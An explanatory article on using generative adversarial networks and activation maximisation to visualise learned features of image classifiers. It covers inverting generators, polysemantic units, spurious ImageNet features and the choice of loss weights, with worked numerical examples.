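# Generating images that show a chosen learned feature of a classifier with generative adversarial networks

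## What a learned feature is and why a generator is used to show it

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "lawn mower" or "bell pepper". Between the pixels and the scores, it computes several long lists of numbers called activations. Any meaning these numbers have comes from training. To find out what raises a particular activation, researchers can make new images in which it is high and look at what appears. This is called feature visualisation. One tool for it is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained so that one of them produces realistic images. Most methods that use a GAN for this purpose date from 2016 to 2024.

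### From image to feature vector to score

It helps to split the classifier in two. The first part, which is nearly the whole network, turns an image x into a feature vector h, the activations of the penultimate layer (the last layer before the class scores). The second part is short enough to write out. The score of class c is

s_c = w_c · h + b_c

Here w_c is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b_c is a single number, the bias. The dot stands for multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

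Suppose a penultimate layer had only three units, which responded to grass, wheels and fur, and a photograph gave activations h = (3, 2, 0.1). With lawn mower weights of (0.5, 1.2, −0.8) and a bias of −0.3, the score would be 1.5 + 2.4 − 0.08 − 0.3 = 3.52. Grass would supply more than a third of the positive evidence for "lawn mower", and knowing this, we would expect the classifier to have trouble recognising a mower in a garage. Real classifiers compute the same kind of sum over far more units, but those units come without labels, which feature visualisation tries to supply.

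In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) worked mainly with CaffeNet, an eight-layer classifier trained on about 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet. Its last three layers are fc6, fc7 (the penultimate layer) and fc8, which outputs the 1,000 class scores.

A unit, or neuron, is one number in a layer, and its activation is the value of that number for a given image. A direction is a weighted combination of units, given by a vector v with one entry per unit. If h is the vector of the layer's activations, v · h measures how strongly the combination is present. A single unit is the simplest direction, with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. The score for class c is w_c · h plus a constant, so w_c is also a direction. Directions matter because a single unit can respond to a mix of different things. *Feature Visualization*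 (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, shows a unit that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. It also adds a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit and gets a black and white mosaic. A feature is what a unit, or a direction across several units, responds to in the input.

### Searching among pixels

The oldest way to show a feature needs no generator. Write a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit when the classifier processes image x. Activation maximisation looks for the image with the largest value:

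x* = arg max a(x), over all images x

The search starts from random noise. The classifier processes the noise, and backpropagation then gives, for every pixel, how much a(x) would rise if that pixel changed slightly. All the pixels move a small step in the direction that raises it:

x ← x + ε ∂a(x)/∂x

with ε as the step size. This repeats until the activation passes a threshold or the steps run out. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out that ordinary training works in nearly the same way, except that here the image changes and the weights stay fixed. Erhan, Bengio and co-workers introduced the method in 2009, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses the same formula and the same update. *Probing the Probes* (2025) adapts it to a direction v by maximising the dot product of v with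 the layer's activations, divided by the length of the activation vector. The division stops the search from winning simply by making all the activations large.

Without constraints, the search usually ends in noise. In the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues, a run on CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output produces a high-frequency pattern that CaffeNet classifies as a bell pepper but no person would recognise as one. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) named such pictures fooling images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They used gradient ascent and evolutionary algorithms to find images that people could not recognise at all but that classifiers assigned to a familiar class with 99.99% confidence.

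Much of the reason is the size of the space. A CaffeNet input has 227 × 227 pixels in three colours, so the optimisation can change 154,587 numbers. Natural photographs make up a tiny fraction of the possible images, and nothing in the formula favours them. The 2019 survey interprets plain activation maximisation probabilistically, as treating every arrangement of pixels as equally likely. The network's architecture also contributes. *Feature Visualization* traces some of the noise to the steps where a network shrinks its internal maps, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but it does not claim to explain the noise fully.

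An image prior solves this problem by keeping the search among natural-looking images. It is often a penalty R, so that the search maximises a(x) − R(x). Hand-made priors include blurring the image slightly at every step, penalising total variation (the differences between neighbouring pixels), and jitter, which shifts the image at random before each step so that only patterns that still activate the feature when shifted build up.

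Recent papers still use these priors. *SALVE* (2025) combines total variation with random jitter, scaling, rotation and cropping to show features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a layer's activations using features, only a few of which are active at once. A newer prior, MACO, treats the picture as a sum of waves, fixes the strength of each wave and lets the search change only how the waves line up. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to maximise the summed activation of several units.

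Hand-made priors such as blur and total variation suppress real edges along with the noise, and they repair little beyond local texture. A search for "bell pepper" that uses them tends to produce several pieces of pepper scattered over one picture. This makes it hard to tell whether the classifier never learned the shape of a whole pepper, or whether adding another patch of shiny green skin was just easier in a search that adjusts pixels one by one.

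A generator is a network G, trained beforehand, that turns a fairly short vector into an image. The search adjusts this vector instead of the pixels, so each step alters the whole picture. When Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues searched this way, with an algorithm they named DGN-AM, the images for many of CaffeNet's classes showed single, well-formed objects. This suggests that the classifier holds information about global structure. To test whether the structure came from the generator instead, they trained classifiers on extra classes of cut-up, recoloured or blurred photographs. The same generator then produced images with those alterations for the extra classes, so it was not simply making every unit's image look like an ordinary photograph.

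### Why not look up real photographs?

A much simpler way to show a learned feature is to run a large collection of photographs through the classifier and keep the ones that activate the unit most. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues gave three reasons for synthesising images instead.

1. The collection has to resemble the classifier's training images, and an outside researcher may not know what those were.
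2. The space of images is so vast that many informative ones may be missing from any collection.
3. A real photograph does not reveal which of its contents matter. If a picture of a lawn mower on grass activates a unit, the unit may respond to the mower, the grass or both. If an image built from scratch to activate the lawn mower unit also contains grass, one can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to that context.

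Some of this holds up less well when the image comes from a GAN. The generator needs training photographs too, though they can differ from the classifier's. In the 2016 experiments, a generator trained on ImageNet also produced clear images for a scene classifier trained on a different collection, MIT Places. The point about missing images seems sound. The 2019 survey shows an image that activates "castle" and "candle" together and resembles a castle on fire, which few photo collections would contain.

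The lawn mower argument is the weakest, because a generator trained on photographs of mowers on grass may add grass whether or not the unit responds to it. *Feature Visualization* places image priors on a scale from no constraint to real photographs. Learned generators are close to the photograph end and share the photographs' risk of misleading correlations. The more realistic the generator, the weaker the evidence that grass in the picture reflects the unit's response. Checking this requires another measurement, such as the unit's activation for a mower on concrete.

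Real photographs, for their part, cannot be an artefact of a generator, because no generator made them. They also cover the whole range of activations, where a search gives only the extreme. (Looking at just the nine strongest photographs, a common habit, loses much of that advantage, since all nine may show the same one of several things the unit responds to.)

There is evidence that people also learn more from natural images that strongly activate a feature than from synthetic ones. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, 2020) measured how well participants could predict a classifier's activations. Participants reached 82% accuracy with synthetic images, compared with 50% for guessing, but they were more accurate, faster and more confident with strongly activating natural images. The synthetic images came from the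 pixel-based method of *Feature Visualization*, not from a GAN, so the result is a reason for caution about GAN images but doesn't show that they have the same weakness.

In practice, optimised images and dataset photographs work best together. In one example from *Feature Visualization*, the optimised image for a unit looked like the top of a dog's head. A set of deliberately varied images, some without eyes, suggested that the unit responded to fur texture instead. The dataset photographs were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with roughly the texture and colour of dog fur.

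### How a GAN works

*Generative Adversarial Nets*, by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, introduced the GAN in 2014. A GAN is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator G takes a latent code z, a vector drawn at random from a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, and returns an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and estimates the probability that it is real. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police.

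Each network has its own loss, a number that training tries to make small. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, writes them as

L_D = −½ E[log D(x)] − ½ E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

L_G = −½ E[log D(G(z))]

where E means the average over real images x or latent codes z. Say the discriminator gives a real photograph 0.9 and a generated image 0.2. Then L_D is about 0.16 and L_G about 0.80. If the generator improves until its images get 0.5, L_G falls to 0.35 and L_D rises to 0.40. L_G is the adversarial loss: it rewards the generator for images that the discriminator rates as real.

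The original theory used a different loss for the generator, log(1 − D(G(z))), which makes one network's gain exactly the other's loss. This works badly in practice because the loss has a small slope early in training, when the generated images are poor and the discriminator confidently rejects them. If D(G(z)) = 0.01, for example, the slope with respect to the discriminator's raw output, before it is converted to a probability, is only 0.01 in size. The slope of −log D(G(z)) is 0.99 in size, so the generator gets a strong training signal.

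Training repeatedly takes a batch of photographs and a batch of latent codes and updates both networks. In theory, it ends when generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator D returns ½ for every image. The proof assumes that training can adjust the distribution directly, but real training adjusts network weights, so the proof doesn't guarantee that it will reach this point. In this basic form, the generator never receives a photograph and learns about photographs only through the discriminator's gradients.

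The best-known failure of generative adversarial networks is mode collapse, in which the generator maps many different latent codes to the same output. Goodfellow says that complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common. In partial collapse, the generator makes many images with the same colours or textures, or several views of one dog. This is a serious defect for feature visualisation because a viewer who sees only one sort of image may conclude that the unit responds to only one sort of thing.

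Later losses have reduced the problem. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025), Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues compared two losses by training small GANs on a benchmark dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image. Both losses included the same two penalties, which keep the discriminator's output from changing too steeply around real and generated images. The GAN trained with the classic loss produced 693 of the 1,000 kinds. The one trained with a "relativistic" loss, which scores each generated image relative to a real one, produced all of them. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) notes that GANs have often scaled less well than diffusion models. However, a GAN needs only one pass to generate an image, while diffusion models usually need many steps.

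Adversarial losses are easily confused with adversarial examples, a confusion that Goodfellow and colleagues addressed in 2014. An adversarial loss trains a generator, whereas an adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually by following a classifier's gradient, so that the classifier gets it wrong. A common example is a school bus labelled "ostrich". Activation maximisation in pixel space readily produces adversarial examples when it starts from a real photograph. The adversarial loss counteracts this by helping to confine the search to images that look real.

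### Four ways to build the generator

The methods differ in what the generator takes as input and in whether anyone has to train it for the purpose.

- Invert the features and search. An inverting generator learns to rebuild images from the feature vectors that a classifier computed for them. A gradient search then looks for an input vector whose image strongly activates the chosen unit. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues built theirs on fc6, one layer before CaffeNet's penultimate layer.
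- Search a GAN that is already trained. The generator takes an ordinary latent code and knows nothing of the target classifier, the network whose feature is to be shown. Only the search connects the two, so there is no new network to train.
- Train a GAN on feature vectors. A feature-conditioned GAN receives h, usually with random noise, and must produce an image that has those features. *Generative Adversarial Nets* already gave the general recipe for conditioning: feed the condition to both the generator and the discriminator. Once training is over, the user sets h and gets an image in one pass, without a search.
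- Map feature vectors into a trained GAN. A small added network translates h into the input of an existing generator, which stays as it is. StyleGAN, a widely used family of GANs, suits this because it first converts its random code into an intermediate "style" vector, and the added network can aim at that vector instead of the raw code.

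## Choosing the feature and how strongly to ask for it

With any generator, the user must choose which feature to show and how high its activation should be. A feature-conditioned GAN also requires values for all the units not under study.

### A class score, a unit or a direction

The simplest target is a class score, because the class already has a name. An image with a high "lawn mower" score can contain anything that raises that score. Such an image is good for a first look at the class but poor for finding out how much the wheels, the handle or the grass contributed.

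Each penultimate unit contributes a separate term to that score, so the user can work out how much each unit matters before making any image. The division of a layer into units also doesn't seem arbitrary. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) compared the units of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, with random mixtures of those units. Most concepts matched an individual unit better than a mixture, contrary to an earlier claim that there was no difference.

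A direction is the better target when a feature is spread over several units. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) points out that a layer can have interpretable directions even when its individual units are not interpretable. The AlexNet result suggests that random directions won't work, so an algorithm has to find good ones. One option is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. The choice of algorithm matters because two algorithms can return different directions for the same layer.

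### Why one unit can respond to unrelated things

The penultimate layer of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer classifier, has 2,048 units. Unit 1929 responds strongly to lipstick and to wild boars, and unit 696 to hedge mazes and toy terriers. Units like these are usually called polysemantic. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) takes these examples from the researchers who developed *PURE* (2024), a method for splitting polysemantic units into purer ones.

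One explanation is that the network has more features to represent than units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained small networks on artificial data in which each feature was usually absent. The networks stored more features than they had dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, two units can hold five features if their directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If the first feature lies along unit 1, its two neighbours also raise unit 1, each by 0.31 times as much as the first feature does (the cosine of 72 degrees). This overlap does little harm as long as the features rarely occur together.

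Polysemantic units can also arise without a shortage of capacity. A layer's features may be at right angles to one another but rotated relative to the units, so that each unit responds to several features. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and co-workers in which the initial weights alone could produce such units, even with enough capacity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

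Whatever the cause, at least two kinds of image can satisfy a request for high activation of unit 1929. A generator with a noise input may produce lipstick from one noise sample and a boar from the next, or a blend of the two, so a single image is not enough to tell what the unit detects.

A unit that detects one thing can also contribute to many classes. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) shows a unit that probably responds to mountains. It contributes to "volcano" and "valley", where mountains are part of what the class means, but also to "marmot" and "ski", where they are only a common background.

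Recent work offers cleaner targets. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) splits one channel (a unit that a network computes at every position in the picture) into several that respond to one concept each. Sparse autoencoders similarly split a whole layer into features, and each feature's direction in that layer can serve as v. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) judges these features mainly by a monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's most activating images are to one another. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applied this score to vision-language models and found more single-concept features with larger autoencoders.

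### Ranking units by their contribution to a class

Nobody wants to inspect 2,048 units for every class. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, shorten the list by computing how much each unit adds to the class score on average:

contribution of unit j to class c = w_cj × (mean of h_j over images of class c)

Here w_cj is the weight of unit j for class c. Singla and Feizi average over the training images that the classifier assigns to the class. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) reports that averaging over the images labeled as that class instead gives the same top five units.

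An invented example shows the calculation. A classifier has only four penultimate units, and its "lawn mower" score has zero bias.

| Unit | Weight for "lawn mower" | Mean activation on the class | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.08 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The contributions add up to 2.26, the average score for the class. Unit 2 has the largest weight but ranks second in contribution because it is less active on mower images than unit 1. If the photographs that most activate unit 2 all contain grass, it is the unit to study, since it supplies nearly half of the average score and may be detecting something other than the mower.

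The ranking is computed for one class at a time, which can mislead. If unit 1 also had a weight of 0.6 for "tractor", it would raise both scores equally and would not help distinguish mowers from tractors. To find the units that separate two classes, one can replace w_cj with the difference between the two classes' weights.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) compares sparse autoencoders trained on contributions with ones trained on activations. In the middle layers of the network, the patterns learned from contributions covered the ImageNet classes better. This gives some support for working with contributions, but only indirect support for using them in the penultimate layer.

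### Spurious features in ImageNet classifiers

Singla and Feizi built their ranking to find spurious features, which often occur with an object but are not part of it, such as fingers for "band aid". Core features always belong to the object. Singla and Feizi used a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the classifier. The units of such "robust" classifiers often correspond to things people can see, and optimising an image for one of these units visibly changes the image.

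The top five units for each of 232 classes gave 1,160 pairs of class and unit, and five crowd workers judged each pair. The workers saw the five images that most activated the unit, chosen from those the classifier assigned to the class. They also saw heatmaps of the regions responsible and versions of the images optimised to activate the unit further. They then decided whether the unit's feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background.

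The majority chose a separate object or the background in 160 pairs across 93 classes. All five units were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". Singla and colleagues later extended the study to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found 630 spurious pairs out of 5,000, affecting 357 classes. *LINE* (2026) still uses the annotations, comparing its automatic descriptions of units with those of other methods on Salient ImageNet's top five features.

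Singla and Feizi tested whether a classifier depends on the features that crowd workers labelled spurious, since the label alone does not prove it. They added noise to the regions that activated each unit and measured the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50. It recognised "drake" (a male duck) with 95.4% accuracy. Noise on any one of the spurious regions, such as the water, reduced this by at least 41.5%, whereas noise on any one of the core regions, such as the bird's head, reduced it by at most 4.6%. So features found in one classifier can matter in another. The list of features is incomplete. Spurious features were more common at ranks four and five than at ranks one to three, which suggests that there are more below rank five. The method may also miss features without a location in the picture, such as a person's gender.

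Neuhaus and colleagues looked for directions instead of single units. For each training image of class c, they multiplied every activation by its weight, giving a list of contributions ψ with entries ψ_j = w_cj h_j. They then applied PCA to these lists. If v_l is the l-th principal direction and ψ̄ is the class average, the component's contribution to the score is

α_l = (sum of the entries of v_l) × (v_l · (ψ − ψ̄))

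The second factor measures how far the image lies from the average along v_l. The first factor converts this distance into score, because the score is the sum of the entries of ψ plus the bias. The class score exactly equals the sum of all the α_l plus a constant. In terms of h, the component is a direction whose entry for unit j is proportional to v_lj w_cj.

The group looked for harmful spurious features, which trigger a class on their own when the object is absent. They optimised a grey image to raise α_l, using a robust ResNet-50. They did this for the 128 components with the most variance in each class and kept the ten whose images the classifier assigned to the class most confidently. One researcher reviewed these for all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, and a second checked the ones marked spurious. The two agreed on 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

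For "hummingbird", one component showed a bird feeder without a bird. The robust classifier and three ordinary ones then classified photographs of feeders, some with bees on them, as hummingbirds. Neuhaus and colleagues also removed the positive part of the spurious components from the class scores. In a test on 30 hand-collected photographs that showed only a bird feeder, buildings by a canal or a US flag, this reduced the number that the robust classifier labelled "hummingbird", "gondola" or "flagpole" from 21 to seven.

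Their total is lower than the 630 pairs from the ranking of single units, but they used a different classifier and a stricter definition. A comparison on the same classifier favours directions over single units. Single units often duplicated one another: for "badger", three of the top five had the same five top images. The top five for "hummingbird" missed the bird feeder. PCA components overlap less because they must be at right angles. Components are therefore better for a first survey of a class, but a single unit is easier to set and interpret once the ranking has identified it.

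### How high to set the feature

Activations have no common scale, so 1.9 may be extreme for one unit and ordinary for another. We can find a unit's range by running the target classifier on validation images, which it did not train on, and recording the unit's activation for each. A sensible upper limit is the 99th percentile, a high value that one real photograph in a hundred still exceeds. In the invented example, the 99th percentile for unit 2 is 1.9, about twice the class mean. The same procedure works for a direction, with v · h in place of the unit's activation.

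The percentile depends on which images it is computed from. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images for each of its 1,000 classes. If a feature occurs in only one class, at most 0.1% of the images contain it, and the 99th percentile of the whole set may come from an image without the feature. Using only images from that class is then better. Fifty images are too few for a reliable 99th percentile, but the training set has about 1,300 per class.

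Values far above the training range give unreliable images because the generator had no photographs with such values to learn from. If unit 2 never exceeded 2.5 when a feature-conditioned GAN was trained and the user requests 19, the generator has to extrapolate, and whatever appears may be an artifact of its weights. Users can't detect this from the class score, which keeps rising with the activation however unrealistic the vector becomes.

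The same problem arises without a GAN. Neuhaus and colleagues limited how far their optimisation could move from the grey image, to avoid the "overactivation" they saw in others' work on maximising single neurons. Methods that search through a generator's input often clip the input values for a similar reason.

Requesting several levels, such as the median, the 90th percentile and the 99th, is more informative than requesting only the highest. If grass becomes denser as unit 2 rises while the rest of the picture stays much the same, the unit is probably related to grass. If the whole scene changes at the last step, the highest level may be outside the region the generator learned to model.

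### Filling in the other coordinates

The values of the other units matter because their combination with the chosen unit may be one that no photograph produces, even when every unit is within its own range.

A class mean is easy to compute and represents the class as a whole. Starting from the class mean, raising unit 2 from 0.9 to 1.9 lifts the lawn mower score from 2.26 to 3.46. But an average may not resemble any real image. A bird feeder is visible in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training images. If a unit activated at 2 when the feeder was present and 0 otherwise, its class mean would be 0.3, a value that occurs in none of the images.

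Sampling from a model of penultimate activations gives variety. Seo, Lee and Kwak (2021), in *On The Distribution of Penultimate Activations of Classification Networks*, derive such a model from the classifier's last-layer weights alone, without using any images. They leave out the bias and write the score of class c as

w_c · h = ‖w_c‖ ‖h‖ (μ_c · u)

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, u = h/‖h‖ is the direction of h, and μ_c = w_c/‖w_c‖ is the direction of the class weights. The softmax takes the exponential of this score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. The same exponential appears in the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution for directions on a sphere:

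p(u | c) = C(κ) exp(κ μ_c · u)

The directions cluster around μ_c, more tightly when κ is larger, and C(κ) makes the total probability one. If κ = ‖w_c‖ ‖h‖ is the same for every class and all classes are equally common, applying Bayes' rule to these distributions gives exactly the classifier's softmax probabilities.

The derivation does not prove that real activations follow this distribution. Multiplying p(u | c) by the same function of u for every class, and rescaling, could give different distributions with the same softmax probabilities. Seo and colleagues have some evidence for their choice. In a small digit classifier with two penultimate units, the activations gathered around the predicted directions as training progressed. Discarding the lengths of h and w_c also reduced the accuracy of nine ImageNet classifiers by only 0.6% to 3.9%.

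For image generation, Seo and colleagues replaced the Gaussian noise in SNGAN, a class-conditional GAN, with samples from these distributions. The samples came from the weights of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They set κ to 5 and multiplied the 128-dimensional samples by 10 to match the length of the usual noise. The generator still received the class label separately. Inception Score (higher is better) rose from 8.406 to 8.511, and Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) fell from 18.867 to 18.764.

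These gains are small, and the experiment did not measure whether the images had the sampled activations. The samples also carried little information about the class, because in 128 dimensions with κ = 5, the average cosine between a sample and its class direction is about 5/128, or 0.04.

Scaling the class weights can also produce unrealistic feature values. For the lawn mower class, the weights point along (0.6, 1.2, −0.3, 0.1), which becomes about (1.06, 2.12, −0.53, 0.18) when scaled to the length of the class-mean vector. Unit 2 is then above its 99th percentile, and unit 3 is negative, although activations in a layer such as ResNet-50's cannot fall below zero. The distribution is also symmetric around its centre, so it cannot represent two units that tend to rise together within a class. If suitable images are available, fitting a distribution to their feature vectors can avoid much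 of this.

For testing one feature, copying the vector of a real image is usually the best choice. The other activations are known to occur together, and the unchanged vector provides a baseline. Suppose one mower photograph in the invented example has h = (2.0, 0.5, 1.0, 0.0). Its score is 1.2 + 0.6 − 0.3 + 0 = 1.5. Raising unit 2 to 1.9 and leaving the rest alone gives

1.2 + 2.28 − 0.3 + 0 = 3.18

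The user gives both vectors to the generator with the same random noise and compares the two images. The user then repeats this with other photographs to check that the result does not depend on one picture. The 3.18 is the score of the requested vector, and the classifier may score the generated image differently.

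## Training a generator to rebuild images from the classifier's activations

Turning the two lawn mower vectors into pictures requires a generator. One way to get one is to train a second network, the inverting generator, to reverse the classifier's computation. The classifier computes a feature vector for each photograph in a large set, and the inverting generator learns to rebuild the photograph from that vector. This training needs no labels because the original photograph is the target output.

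In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a generator with a simple loss, the squared difference between the pixels of the rebuilt image and those of the original. The rebuilt images were blurred because many natural images share almost the same feature vector, and the average of those images minimises the expected squared error. The generator therefore blurs any detail whose position the vector doesn't determine. For example, suppose a pixel at the edge of a blade of grass is black (0) in half of the possible images and white (1) in the other half. Either value gives an average squared error of 0.5, whereas grey (0.5) gives 0.25.

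The blur shows what the vector does not determine, but it also removes fur, grass and other textures that units often respond to. To get sharp images, Dosovitskiy and Brox added two more terms to the loss in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016). DGN-AM searches the inputs to their generators.

### Four networks, two of them fixed

Training involves four networks:

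- The encoder E is the classifier, cut off after the chosen layer. It receives a photograph x and returns the feature vector h = E(x). Its weights stay fixed.
- The generator G receives h and returns an image G(h).
- The comparison network C receives the photograph and the rebuilt image separately and returns a list of activations for each. In most of the experiments, C was CaffeNet up to pool5, the pooled output of its last convolutional layer. Its weights also stay fixed.
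- The discriminator D receives one image at a time, either a photograph or a rebuilt one, and does the same job as in an ordinary GAN.

To invert fc6, G passes the 4,096 activations through three fully connected layers, arranges the result on a 4 × 4 grid and doubles the grid's width and height six times, which gives 256 × 256 pixels. The image is then cropped to CaffeNet's input size of 227 × 227. The cropped image has about 38 pixel values for every activation in h, so G has to supply much of the fine detail from what it learned about photographs in general.

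The discriminator D has five convolutional layers and then averages over all positions in the image, so its output depends mainly on local texture and much less on overall layout. In the first version of the paper, Dosovitskiy and Brox also gave D the feature vector so that it could, in principle, reject a realistic image of the wrong thing. In the final version, D does not receive the feature vector.

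Each training step uses 64 photographs. E computes their vectors, G turns the vectors into images, and both C and D process the photographs and the rebuilt images. Backpropagation carries the loss through C and D to G, and only G's weights change. A separate update trains D with the usual discriminator loss. To keep D from improving much faster than G, Dosovitskiy and Brox skipped D's update whenever its loss fell below a tenth of G's adversarial loss. They trained for 500,000 to 1,000,000 steps, or roughly 25 to 50 passes through ImageNet.

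### The three-part loss

The generator's loss is a weighted sum:

L_G = λ_img L_img + λ_feat L_feat + λ_adv L_adv

The three terms are

L_img = Σ ‖G(h_i) − x_i‖²

L_feat = Σ ‖C(G(h_i)) − C(x_i)‖²

L_adv = −Σ log D(G(h_i))

where the sums run over the photographs x_i in the batch and h_i = E(x_i). The image loss L_img compares pixels, the feature loss L_feat compares activations in C, and L_adv is the usual adversarial loss.

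The published weights are λ_img = 0.000002, λ_feat = 0.01 and λ_adv = 100. Dosovitskiy and Brox point out that the adversarial loss does not dominate, even though its weight is 50 million times the image weight. For each image, L_adv is a single number, while L_img sums 154,587 squared differences and L_feat sums 9,216, one for each activation in pool5.

The weights bring the two losses to a similar size. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 255 and a rebuilt image is off by 20 at each of its 154,587 values. Its image loss is 154,587 × 20², or about 62 million, which the weight reduces to 124. If D gives the same image a probability of 0.3, the adversarial loss is 1.2, which the weight raises to 120.

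These weights assume that the losses are summed over pixels and activations. If the software averages them instead, the same balance needs weights of about 0.3 for the image loss and 92 for the feature loss. The feature weight also depends on the comparison network, and 0.01 is the value for pool5.

### What each term contributes

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained generators for fc6 with some of the loss terms removed and compared the rebuilt images. *Supplementary material for "Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics"* (2016) adds the case without the image loss.

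| Terms kept | Rebuilt image | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Blurred | The output is an average of all images that fit the vector |
| Image and adversarial | Sharp, but the objects are not those in the photograph | Any realistic image that roughly fits the blurred one has a low loss |
| Image and feature | Noisy, with high-frequency artefacts | Many unnatural images have the same features as a natural one |
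| Feature and adversarial | Close to the full result, with artefacts at the border and sometimes inside the picture | The image loss steadies the training, which is more sensitive to its settings without it |
| All three | Sharp, with the main content preserved | |

Leaving out the feature loss does the most damage for feature visualisation because the failure is hard to notice. Blur and noise are obvious, but anyone who has only a feature vector, and no original photograph for comparison, will mistake a sharp, natural picture of the wrong object for a success.

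Dosovitskiy and Brox compared the reconstructions mostly by eye, but they also measured the error in the pixels and in the activations of the inverted layer. They divided the distance between a photograph and its reconstruction by the average distance between two different test images, so an error of 100% is no better than picking a test image at random. At fc6, the generator trained with the image loss alone had a pixel error of 46% and a feature error of 79%. Training with all three loss terms raised the pixel error to 55% and lowered the feature error to 48%.

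Feature error matters more here than pixel error, so the blurred images' lower pixel error is not a reason to prefer them. The blurred image has a feature error of 79%, which means the classifier's response to it has little in common with its response to the photograph. The image is therefore poor evidence of what the activations represent. Pixel error can favour an image that looks less like the original. If a picture has black and white stripes, a plain grey image is half as far from it as the same stripes shifted by one stripe width, although the shifted stripes look far more like the original.

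A low feature error is not enough either. Mahendran and Vedaldi's pixel-by-pixel search minimises the distance to a given feature vector, with only a total variation penalty as the image prior. It reached a feature error of 16% at fc7, the penultimate layer, compared with 45% for the full inverting generator. But its images had a pixel error of 82% and, like fooling images, hardly looked natural.

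Another test repeatedly fed the rebuilt image back into the classifier and had the generator rebuild an image from the resulting features. With the image loss alone, the picture quickly drifted from the original, but with the full loss it began to change noticeably only after four to eight rounds. Most of what the generator changes in the first round evidently has little effect on the features the classifier computes.

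Using CaffeNet's pool5 as the comparison network gave the best images, but the main features of the photographs were also preserved with a network trained on video without labels, with CaffeNet's fc6, and even with a CaffeNet with random weights. For images rebuilt from fc6, the feature error was 57% with the video network and 48% with pool5. The lower error with pool5 is probably partly due to using the same classifier as encoder and comparison network. Features taken from the discriminator did not give satisfactory results.

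In 2016, researchers largely assumed that distances between activations reflect what people see as similar, and Dosovitskiy and Brox ran no psychological experiments to check. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) tested the assumption on a large set of human similarity judgements. Distances between deep features agreed with those judgements much better than older pixel-based measures did. This held for several architectures and for networks trained with or without labels, which fits the finding that the video network also worked.

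### A version with more losses and added noise

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, first made this recipe more elaborate and then found that most of the additions did not improve the images. They wanted G followed by E to act as a denoising autoencoder, a network that takes a corrupted vector and returns a cleaner one. A gradient search over codes can use the cleaning step to stay near realistic vectors. They therefore added a fourth loss, which compares the fc6 activations of the rebuilt image with the vector that G received:

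L_h = ‖E(G(h)) − h‖²

During training, they also added random noise to the image, the pool5 activations and h. The noise had a standard deviation of about 1% of the mean pixel value for the image and about 10% of the mean activation for the two layers.

Changing the amount of noise, or adding it in fewer places, did not give visibly better reconstructions. Nguyen and colleagues also trained generators without noise, using a feature loss at pool5, at fc6 (L_h) or at both. Pool5 alone gave the best images. This variant combines the pool5 loss with the image loss and the adversarial loss, as in the original method of Dosovitskiy and Brox. It produced better images than the full version with noise and all four losses, but the search moved slightly more slowly from one kind of image to another. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a loss at fc6 gives worse images because it enforces the right abstract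 content but constrains local texture too little.

"Best" here refers to how the images looked, which Nguyen and colleagues judged by eye. They dropped L_h, the only loss that directly penalizes a difference between the image's fc6 activations and the requested ones. Someone who wants to show a feature may care more about matching those activations than about a small gain in image quality, and then has a reason to keep L_h or at least to measure the distance between E(G(h)) and h.

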